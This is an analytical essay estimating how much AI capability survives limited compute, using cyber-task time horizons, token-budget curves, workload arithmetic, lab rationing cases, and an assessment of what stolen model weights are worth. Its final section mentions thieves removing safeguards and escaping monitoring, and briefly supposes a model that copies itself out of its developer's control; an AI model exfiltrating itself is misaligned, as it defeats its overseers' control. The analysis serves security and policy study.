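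Running at the higher budget was not expensive. AISI's runs with the 50-million-token cap cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's runs cost from under $1 on easier tasks to nearly $100 on a few of the hardest. If 1% of the tokens are output, a full 50-million-token run includes 500,000 output tokens, which take about 83 minutes to generate at 100 tokens per second. An operator with a single server could manage that for a few tasks, but hundreds of tasks with several attempts at each would be a problem.

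Irregular suggests choosing a budget by its cost per success:

cost per success = total cost of all attempts / number of successes

With a very small budget, almost every run fails, and the number of tokens used per success is high. That number falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular both found this pattern on their difficult tasks.

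The budget that uses the fewest tokens per success can solve fewer tasks than a larger one. In AISI's example, attempts of 2 million tokens use 40 million per success (2 million / 0.05), while attempts of 50 million use up to 167 million. If every task had the same 5% chance of success, 25 short attempts at each would solve 72% of them and use as many tokens as one long attempt. But the 5% could also consist of a few easy tasks that the model always solves, in which case 25 short attempts would still solve only 5%. Some tasks were never solved below 10 million tokens, which suggests that repeating short attempts wouldn't help on part of the suite. Short attempts suit an operator who wants as many successes as possible on any tasks, but one who needs a particular hard task done may need a long run.

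The Last Ones is a single long task with 32 steps, scored by the share of steps the agent completes. In a separate study of such exercises, *Measuring AI agents' progress on multi-step cyber attack scenarios* (2026), Folkerts, Payne and colleagues found gains of up to 59% when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens. A model with that gain keeps about 63% of its progress when its budget is cut from 100 million tokens to 10 million.

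In McFadyen and colleagues' data, three of the five models were still improving on The Last Ones at 100 million tokens. The two that had levelled off were the oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps. A flat curve can therefore mean that a model is too weak for the task or that it has nearly finished it, and in both cases setting the budget modestly below 100 million tokens loses little progress.

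### The time horizon at a smaller cap

Time horizons depend less than success rates do on how many hard tasks a benchmark contains. AISI estimated horizons for its narrow cyber tasks at several token budgets, using a success rate of 80% rather than 50%. At each budget, a run counted as a success only if the agent succeeded within that many tokens.

AISI estimates that the frontier time horizon is roughly 14 hours with a budget of 50 million tokens per task, but about 2 hours with 2.5 million. One recent model's horizon fell from around 4 hours to around 40 minutes with the same reduction in budget.

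If the horizon *h* follows a power law in the budget *B*, two points are enough to find the exponent:

h = k × B^γ

γ = ln(14 / 2) / ln(50 / 2.5) ≈ 0.65

For the individual model, γ is about 0.60. The table interpolates between the two measured budgets and extends the lines one step below the smaller one.

| Token budget | Frontier horizon | Individual model | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 14 hours | 4 hours | AISI's estimate |
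| 25 million | 8.9 hours | 2.6 hours | interpolated |
| 10 million | 4.9 hours | 1.5 hours | interpolated |
| 5 million | 3.1 hours | 1 hour | interpolated |
| 2.5 million | 2 hours | 40 minutes | AISI's estimate |
| 500,000 | 42 minutes | 15 minutes | extrapolated |

Cutting the token budget tenfold reduces the frontier horizon to about 22% of its original length. Doubling the horizon takes 2.9 times as many tokens. The exponent is close to the lower end of the range that AISI reports for tokens and human time, if AISI's figure describes human time as a function of tokens.

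AISI's horizons are rounded, so the exponent is uncertain. If the true values were 2.5 and 13.5 hours, the exponent would be 0.56 and a tenfold cut in the token budget would leave 27% of the horizon. If they were 1.5 and 14.5 hours, it would be 0.76 and the cut would leave 17%. Two points are also too few to show whether the relation is a power law, so the last row of the table is little more than a guess. The estimates for short tasks need extra caution because Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty is flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a tenfold loss of horizon in that range should matter less than one among longer tasks.

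With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, a frontier agent still succeeds about 80% of the time on two-hour cyber tasks, and more often on shorter ones. Most of the loss falls on longer tasks, though some attempts at those will still succeed. A 78% shorter horizon therefore does not mean that 78% of an operator's work fails. An operator whose tasks all take a person less than an hour might barely notice the cap.

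An operator who always has the newest model but can use only 2.5 million tokens per task would be about a year behind one who can use 50 million. AISI's earlier research found that, at 2.5 million tokens per task, the frontier horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Going from 2 hours to 14 takes 2.8 doublings, or about 13 months at that rate. A thief with a single stolen model doesn't catch up by waiting for newer models, because the weights stay as they were when stolen.

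### Why newer models lose more

For models released in the year before its July analysis, AISI found that the frontier trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the horizon at the smaller budget doubled every 4.7 months that year, the ratio of the larger-budget horizon to the smaller-budget one would have grown about 2.9-fold, from about 2.4 to its current 7. Cutting the budget from 50 million tokens to 2.5 million now leaves a frontier agent with 14% of its horizon, but on this estimate it would have left about 41% a year earlier.

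McFadyen and colleagues examined individual tasks to find the source of such changes. They counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two separate runs solved it. The analysis covered six benchmarks and left out The Last Ones. Newer models had more tasks within reach on all six, and on most of them the largest gains were on the hardest tasks. Newer models also solved the tasks within their reach more reliably on every benchmark except HealthBench.

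Efficiency improved less consistently. Newer models used fewer output tokens per solved task on four benchmarks, but not clearly fewer on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. The pattern was similar when the researchers compared only tasks that every model could solve. AISI also reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

A cap therefore reduces a newer model's performance more, partly because the newer model can do long tasks that earlier models could not do at any budget. In a July note on measuring ability, METR (2026) makes a similar point about money. It sees some reason to think that new models matter most at high spending, where they reach scores that earlier models could hardly have reached at any price. If new models were simply more efficient, they would instead reach every old score at a fixed fraction of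 the old cost.

In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Tillman (2026) argues that models learn to use extra compute during reinforcement learning, where each task uses only a limited amount. He argues that early reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 benefited from more thinking only up to roughly the maximum they had used in training. Some recent models keep improving far beyond that amount, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation.

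His definition needs a training limit that a single huge task can't distort. He uses N, the compute per task below which 99% of all training compute was spent. Two quantities then describe what happens above N. The *ceiling* is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. If a model improves up to 20 times N and no further, its ceiling is 20. The *slope* compares the gains beyond N with the trend below it. Let f(C) be the performance that the earlier trend predicts at compute C. The slope p is the number that makes this equation match the measured result:

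performance at C = f(N) + p × [f(C) − f(N)]

A slope of 1 means the old trend continues, and a slope of 0 means the extra compute doesn't raise the score. Suppose a model scores 40% at N, and the trend predicts 60% at ten times N. If the model scores 55% instead, the slope p is 15 / 20, or 0.75. Tillman expects the slope to fall as compute moves further past N.

If an older model also scores 40% at N but has a slope of 0, cutting the budget from ten times N to N lowers the newer model's score from 55% to 40% and leaves the older model's at 40%. The newer model loses more only because it scored higher at the larger budget. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually also start succeeding at smaller budgets, so in practice the newer model will often still be ahead after the cut. Low retained capability is therefore no reason for an operator with little compute to prefer an older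 model.

Tillman thinks that developers began to master compute extrapolation only in the twelve months before his November 2026 essay, and perhaps only in some domains. The timing roughly fits AISI and Irregular's finding that models from November 2025 onwards made better use of large budgets. But outsiders don't know N for these models. Developers may have started training on much longer tasks, which would raise N and produce the same curves without any extrapolation. Both explanations imply the same loss today for an operator with a cap, but they differ about the future. Tillman expects better context management and teams of agents to raise both the ceiling and the slope, in which case a fixed cap will reduce future models' performance even more.

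### Where extra tokens stop helping

Capping the token budget does not reduce performance on every kind of task as steeply as it does on cyber tasks. On SWE-Bench Pro, almost doubling the budget added 0.3 points, and only 0.3% of the runs with feedback used up their 30 million tokens. In their March study, AISI and Irregular noted results from METR suggesting that gains at large budgets may not hold for all software tasks.

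Ord points to a chart from METR's evaluation of GPT-5 that plots time horizon against cost. The line for every agent eventually flattens, while the human line keeps rising because an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much in wages as a one-hour task. On the flat part of these agent curves, an operator could cut spending considerably without shortening the time horizon. However, GPT-5 came out in August 2025, before the models that AISI and Irregular found to make better use of large budgets, so the curves for current agents may flatten only at much higher spending.

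In *Expenditure on Agents*, Cunningham (2026) argues from the price of completed tasks that agents can usually either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all. Returns to spending on agents therefore diminish faster than returns to spending on people, and an operator who caps spending on each task at the cost of human labour should lose few tasks that the agent could have completed.

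This is compatible with AISI's steep curves because such a cap is far looser than the ones AISI tested. At an illustrative wage of $100 per hour, a person's work on a 14-hour task costs $1,400, while an average AISI run at the 50-million cap costs about $10. The agent is therefore much cheaper than a person throughout the range from 10 million to 50 million tokens, where AISI measured these gains. An operator who pays market prices has little reason to stop in that range, but one with few accelerators may have to, because it can't buy more tokens at that price.

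Some work has no natural end point, so an agent can always spend more on it. METR (2026) proposes measuring ability at such work by an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become more cost-effective than agents. It tries the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimates that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour, and an agent's returns can be plotted on the same scale. The measure includes the cost of experiments as well as tokens. A shortage of accelerators raises both costs, so people would become the better investment at a smaller budget for an operator with few accelerators.

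Differences in feedback seem to explain much of why extra tokens help some kinds of work more than others. AISI suggests that more compute helps most where an agent can check its work and recover from mistakes, as in code, cyber tasks and mathematics, and may help less where feedback is missing, late or noisy. The HealthBench results fit this explanation, but the SWE-Bench Pro results don't, since its agents can run code and still gained almost nothing from the last 14 million tokens, perhaps because 16 million were already enough for most of the tasks they could solve.

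In METR's latest results, some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained much weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new evaluations in November of public models on work relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

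If a model produces no useful evaluation designs with a large token budget, a smaller budget cannot make it perform worse at that task. A token cap may therefore matter less to an operator who wants help choosing research directions than to one who wants working code, because the model was not much help with choosing research directions even without the cap.

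## Estimating what a limited operator keeps

To estimate what an operator with few accelerators can still do, an analyst works from the hardware towards the tasks:

1. Convert the accelerators into tokens per day for the model in question.
2. Describe the workload: how many tasks arrive each day, how long each would take a skilled person, and whether anything can check the results.
3. Choose a token budget per task.
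4. Read the success rate at that budget from a capability curve for the same model, harness and kind of task.
5. Count as failures any runs that would finish after their deadline.
6. Multiply the number of tasks attempted by the success rate that remains.

In symbols,

tasks solved per day = min(Q, D / u) × p

where Q is the number of tasks that arrive per day, D the tokens the hardware can process per day, u the average number of tokens a run uses, and p the share of runs that succeed in time. The budget is an upper limit on u. Agents often finish or give up early, so using the budget in place of u gives a cautious estimate.

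### A billion tokens a day

Suppose an operator's hardware processes a billion tokens a day, including input, and its agents write 1% of them. The price-based estimate for eight GPUs running Kimi K2.6 is about 1.7 billion a day, and the same hardware would process fewer with a larger model. A billion tokens is enough for 20 runs of 50 million tokens each or 400 runs of 2.5 million.

AISI's time horizons for cyber tasks show roughly what each budget can reach. A frontier agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 14 hours if it has 50 million tokens, and on two-hour tasks if it has 2.5 million. To estimate success on other lengths, the analyst also needs to know how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A simple assumption is that the agent succeeds half the time on tasks five times as long as its 80% horizon. If t is the task's length and h the 80% horizon, an S-shaped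 curve through those two points is

p = 1 / (1 + ¼ × (t / h)^0.86)

| Expert time per task | Success at 2.5 million tokens | Solved per day, 400 runs | Success at 50 million tokens | Solved per day, 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 93% | 372 | 99% | 20 |
| 2 hours | 80% | 320 | 96% | 19 |
| 14 hours | 43% | 171 | 80% | 16 |
| 40 hours | 23% | 93 | 62% | 12 |

If 400 tasks are waiting, agents on the small budget solve more of them at every length. But the lower rows probably overstate how many they solve, because some of AISI's tasks went unsolved until agents had more than 10 million tokens, and a smooth curve does not capture such thresholds.

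Most operators with little hardware will not have 400 hard tasks a day. Suppose one has ten tasks of 14 hours each. With 50 million tokens per task, it uses half of its daily supply and solves eight on average. With 2.5 million per task, it solves about four and leaves 97.5% of its tokens unused. An operator with a thousand times the hardware would also solve about eight of the ten, so the small operator's retained capability is 1. The small operator falls behind only when it has more than 20 such tasks a day. If 400 arrive every day, the large operator solves 320. The small one can either give 20 tasks 50 million tokens each and solve 16, or give all 400 tasks 2.5 million each and solve about 171.

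Deadlines can change this result completely. If 1% of the tokens are output, the hardware generates 10 million output tokens a day, or 116 per second in total. Twenty simultaneous runs would each get fewer than six per second and take the whole day to finish. If the answers are worthless after three hours, all 20 runs fail, even though the capability curve predicts an 80% success rate. To meet the deadline, the operator could run at most two at a time, and with a batch that small the hardware would probably process fewer than a billion tokens a day.

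### Three workloads on the same hardware

Short expert questions need a different conversion from hardware to tokens because they have little input, so the model writes most of the tokens. Dividing the calculated short-context rate for eight GPUs by 18, to match prices, gives about 210 million written tokens a day. For a larger model, 100 million a day is reasonable.

At 10,000 tokens per question, the hardware can answer 10,000 questions a day. An operator with fewer questions loses essentially no capability. Harder questions reach the limit sooner because they need longer answers. At the length of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's full-effort answers on MathArena Apex, the hardware could attempt about 1,160 such problems a day and get about 760 right. An effort setting of 25 would raise the number of correct answers only to about 870.

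This operator can also take on a few long software projects. It can make one attempt a day, or 30 a month, at MirrorCode's usual allowance of 1 billion tokens per attempt. If half succeed, it rebuilds 15 programs a month. The large operator would not finish a single attempt much sooner, but it could rebuild hundreds of programs in the time this one rebuilds a few. An operator with a tenth of the hardware could still make three attempts a month.

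The small operator loses most on research that needs thousands of agents. If a thousand agents each use 50 million tokens a day, they use 50 billion together, and this operator can run only 20 of them. It therefore needs 50 days to finish what the large operator finishes in one. That wait is tolerable for a single round of work, but research usually proceeds in rounds, each depending on the results of the last. Thirty rounds that each take the large operator a day would take the small one about four years.

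The result is similar when an operator makes very many attempts at one hard problem. Suppose each attempt uses 2.5 million tokens and has a 0.04% chance of success, and a checker can recognise a success. The large operator's 10,000 attempts have a 98% chance of producing at least one success. The small operator can make only 400 attempts a day, which gives it a 15% chance on the first day, and it needs 25 days to match the large operator.

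The estimate for research is still too high if the research is on AI, because the experiments need accelerators too. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that experiments take up most of the compute that AI laboratories pay for. An operator with one server would have to divide it between the agents and the experiments they propose.

### Moving the assumptions by a factor of three

Most of these inputs are uncertain by a factor of three or more. The next table starts from a budget of a billion tokens a day, split equally among 50 tasks of 14 hours each, so each task gets 20 million. No task gets more than 50 million tokens, and retained capability is measured against success on the same tasks at that limit.

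| Change | Tokens per task | Success | Solved per day | Retained capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 million | 71% | 35 of 50 | 0.88 |
| Three times the tokens per day | 50 million | 80% | 40 of 50 | 1.00 |
| A third of the tokens per day | 6.7 million | 56% | 28 of 50 | 0.71 |
| Tasks a third as long | 20 million | 86% | 43 of 50 | 0.94 |
| Tasks three times as long | 20 million | 48% | 24 of 50 | 0.79 |
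| A third as many tasks | 50 million | 80% | 14 of 17 | 1.00 |
| Three times as many tasks | 6.7 million | 56% | 85 of 150 | 0.71 |
| Success falls more slowly with length | 20 million | 75% | 37 of 50 | 0.93 |
| Success falls faster with length | 20 million | 44% | 22 of 50 | 0.55 |

The last two rows change the assumption that the agent succeeds half the time on tasks five times as long as its 80% horizon. One uses 15 times instead of five, and the other uses 1.7 times.

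An analyst who overestimates the hardware threefold therefore overestimates success by much less than threefold, 71% instead of 56%. How steeply success falls with task length matters more, and it can't be worked out from AISI's 80% horizons alone. If success falls faster with length and the operator also has only a third of the tokens, it solves just 10% of the tasks, or five of the 50. It could solve about as many by picking six or seven and giving each the full 50 million tokens. An analyst with access to the model should use any testing time to measure this steepness, by running tasks well above the estimated horizon and recording how often the model still succeeds.

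Published evaluations rarely help estimate how much capability a limited operator keeps, because they concentrate on a single compute budget. McFadyen and colleagues argue that results at both large and small budgets matter, because large budgets show what well-resourced actors could achieve and small ones show what a model offers to people with little compute, including those who would misuse it.

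### Signs of a bad estimate

Several warning signs are visible without repeating any of the work:

- The estimate rests on a score with no stated budget. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a security model, points out that such a number "measures the budget as much as the model".
- It compares the best of many attempts by one model with a single attempt by another. The gap then includes the effect of extra compute.
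- It relies on one benchmark. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared agents on offensive and defensive security work. Success on the offensive benchmark, Cybench, rose with spending. On the defensive one, the runs that cost more did not reliably score higher, and Claude Opus 4.8 got the top score at a lower cost than some of its rivals.
- The curve comes from another harness. In *AgentXploit* (2026), quadrupling the token cap raised the success of OpenAI's Codex agent from 38.4% to 45.8%. With a cap matched to that of the paper's own system, Codex reached 46.3%, while that system reached 59.3%. Anyone who estimated what an operator could do from the Codex curve would have missed 13 points that no increase in Codex's budget had supplied.
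- The curve comes from a weaker model or an easier set of tasks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens added almost nothing, because the models had nearly always succeeded before 2.5 million if they succeeded at all. An analyst who took this as a general rule would wrongly conclude that 2.5 million tokens are also enough for the frontier agents in AISI's cyber tests.
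- It gives a retained capability without the length of the queue or the time allowed. The same operator in the examples above keeps everything on ten tasks and about half on 400.

A small test can fix some of these problems. *Beyond Success Rate* ran DeepSeek V4 Flash at two spending caps, $2.10 and $4.20. The higher cap scored 0.9 points more, with an uncertainty range from 4.9 points worse to 6.9 better. That range is too wide to prove that the extra money is wasted, and only a larger test would have revealed a curve as steep as the one for Codex's fourfold increase. An analyst should therefore report the range as well as the difference.

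### How a laboratory short of compute rations its service

Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer also known as Z.ai, is a real example of an operator with good weights and too few accelerators. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Zhipu and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, combined.

When Zhipu released GLM-4.7, so many people signed up for its coding service that users ran into errors and delays at peak times. The company responded by cutting new daily subscriptions by 80% from 23 January and giving priority to existing users, according to Wallstreetcn's *Demand is too hot!* (2026). Three weeks later it raised the price for new subscribers by at least 30% (Li and Cash, *Chinese AI startup Zhipu hikes prices for coding plan as demand rises*, 2026). It then released its next model, GLM-5, in stages: subscribers on the most expensive plan got full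 access first, those on the middle plan faced possible limits at peak times, and those on the cheapest plan had to wait. The company apologized and offered refunds, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai apologizes for GLM rollout*.

Zhipu's announced measures limited who could use the model and when, but did not reduce how much it thought on each task. By the arithmetic, limiting access is better than reducing thinking when tasks are hard and customers pay for finished code. Zhipu may have changed how it ran the model without announcing it, so this case doesn't prove that subscribers got the model's full ability.

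DeepSeek has used prices to ration compute by time of day. In July 2026 it announced that it would double its prices at peak hours, as DIGITIMES reported in *DeepSeek V4 introduces utility-style AI pricing* (2026). Customers can avoid the higher price if their agents can work overnight. DeepSeek is also moving to Chinese chips. Shan and Patel (2026) write in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that the company has models but cannot buy the compute it needs, and they expect it to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware by 2027 or 2028.

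A laboratory can also try to get more from the compute it has. Epoch AI considers whether a developer with a tenth of its rivals' compute can keep up by inventing better methods, copying its rivals' methods, or training on the outputs of their models (distillation). Inventing and copying methods help laboratories with more compute about as much as those with less, so they don't close the gap. Distillation might make up for a severalfold gap in compute, but probably not a tenfold one.

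Distillation is also an alternative to short thinking. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs uses about a fifth as many parameters per token as R1 and keeps about 70% of R1's accuracy on both AIME and GPQA Diamond. But creating such a model first takes compute. Epoch AI estimates the training data at around 4 billion tokens, which the operator in the examples above would need 40 days to generate. Distillation therefore makes sense for a long queue of fairly easy tasks but very little sense for a few hard ones.

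### Are stolen weights worth much without accelerators?

Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's Meselson Center, gave the best-known case for worrying about theft of model weights in the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Someone who steals the weights of a model like GPT-4 avoids the cost of training it, which was an estimated $78 million for GPT-4. RAND put the compute for running the model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, which Nevo called "negligible". The thief also escapes the developer's monitoring and can train away the model's safeguards.

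In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a list he describes as hastily written, Dave Banerjee argues that a thief could not make money by selling public access to a stolen model, because even a state such as Russia has too few GPUs and too little scale to match OpenAI's prices. He allows an exception for an unreleased model that offers better value than anything on the market, but expects the developer to respond by releasing its best model. He adds in a note that corporate bureaucracy might slow that response.

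Both arguments predate much of the growth in token use, which affects them differently. In 2024, a thousand-token answer cost half a cent. At the same price per token, a 50-million-token agent run would cost $250, although caching makes agents cheaper, and AISI's runs with this cap averaged about $10. Even at $250 per run, the cost of training GPT-4 would pay for 312,000 runs, so Nevo's comparison still holds for a thief who wants a few tasks done.

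It holds less well for a thief who wants a large research effort. A thousand agents that each make one such run a day would cost up to $250,000 a day, and the total would reach $78 million in about ten months. At $10 per run, reaching that total would take 21 years, so the comparison depends heavily on how well the thief runs the model. It also assumes that the thief can buy compute. Running stolen weights requires control of the accelerators, which may be scarce at any price for someone under export controls.

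Banerjee's argument about selling access has become stronger. Faisal (2026), in *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950*, reports that requests to DeepSeek's live service averaged about 98,000 input tokens over two hours in December. Hardware that processes a billion tokens a day could serve about 10,000 such requests a day. GPT-5.6 Sol made 28 calls per task on SWE-Bench Pro at its highest tested effort, and at that rate 10,000 requests would complete about 360 coding tasks. That could be very useful to one organisation but is far too little for a public service.

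Nevo and Banerjee disagree less than they seem to. Nevo told Rodriguez that the value of stolen weights depends on what the thief wants, and that he worries more about misuse than competition. If someone can use a model to do something terrible, he does not much care that the developer has a better one a few months later. Banerjee also lists misuse among the reasons to steal a model.

The other motives for theft that Banerjee considers differ in how much compute they require. A thief who publishes the weights for ideological reasons needs hardly any. A thief who sells them to another state leaves the buyer to find the compute, and Banerjee doubts that buyers would pay much while open-weight models are only a few months behind. He sees more value in stealing an unreleased model that speeds up AI research, and gives the example of one that makes its owner's research five times as fast. But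 that speed-up probably depends on running many copies and testing their ideas, so a thief with one server would get only a small part of it, while a state with large data centres would get much more. Banerjee also considers a model that copies itself out of its developer's control. It would have to find accelerators like any other operator.

Some misuse needs so little compute that a shortage offers no protection against it. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) simulated several harmful uses of AI with models under 30 billion parameters and found that consumer hardware could run nearly all of them. Puri concedes that models of this size may not yet be good enough to succeed at every one. Where they are good enough, a criminal doesn't need to steal a frontier model, so these uses don't make its weights more valuable.

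### Why falling prices help a thief less

The price of AI is falling quickly. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. Since 2023, that price has fallen by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year. In January 2025, one of OpenAI's o3 models cost about $0.30 per question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored about the same for $0.0004 per question.

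The rate varies with the subject and with how long ago models first reached a given score. Roodman and Bye's summary of the study, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), gives a fall of 7- to 10-fold per year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. The price of a score falls 75-fold per year when models first reach it and 4.7-fold per year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new level of performance before competition brings the price down. An earlier study, *The Price of Progress* by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), found a fall of 5- to 10-fold per year.

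Most of this fall comes from replacing one model with another. GPT-5.6 Luna is cheaper than o3 because it is a better model, and someone who holds only o3's weights cannot turn them into Luna's. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses 21,024 posted prices to separate this effect from price cuts on existing models. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token of the same model fell by only about 7% a year, while prices adjusted for capability fell by about 40% a year, entirely because better models entered the market.

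Zhu's 40% decline is much slower than Roodman's 13-fold decline, partly because Zhu tracks the price per token across the whole market, while Roodman tracks the cheapest way to complete a question. Zhu also found no clear fall in the price per completed task, but he does not treat this as a test of Roodman's result because his data cover only 14 of the 87 models that set Roodman's lowest prices.

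An operator with fixed weights still benefits from cheaper hardware and better serving software. Posted prices may hide some of this benefit, because a provider whose costs fall can keep its price the same. Epoch AI's chip data are a more direct measure, and they show that Nvidia's GB300 delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 did in 2016, or an improvement of about 1.5-fold per year over nine years. Software adds to that, as the recent gains in serving DeepSeek V4 Pro show. An operator that can't buy new chips gets only the software gains.

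If hardware improves 1.5-fold per year, a fixed budget will cover 2.25 times as many tokens after two years. That would lengthen a two-hour time horizon to about 3.4 hours, based on the relation between budget and time horizon in AISI's cyber tests. If the 13-fold annual fall in the price of a given level of performance continued, a customer who can switch models would see that price fall 169-fold over the same two years.

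This difference makes selling access to a stolen model even less attractive. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, makes the same point about open-weight models, noting that new frontier models are better than older ones and cheaper at any given level of performance. If a thief could match the market price on the day of the theft, and its costs then fell 1.5-fold in a year while the market price fell 13-fold, it would need to charge almost nine times the market price to break even. Prices fall fastest just after models reach a new level of performance, so a thief who had stolen the best model would lose its customers soonest. Losing customers wouldn't matter to a thief who wanted the model for a few tasks of its own.
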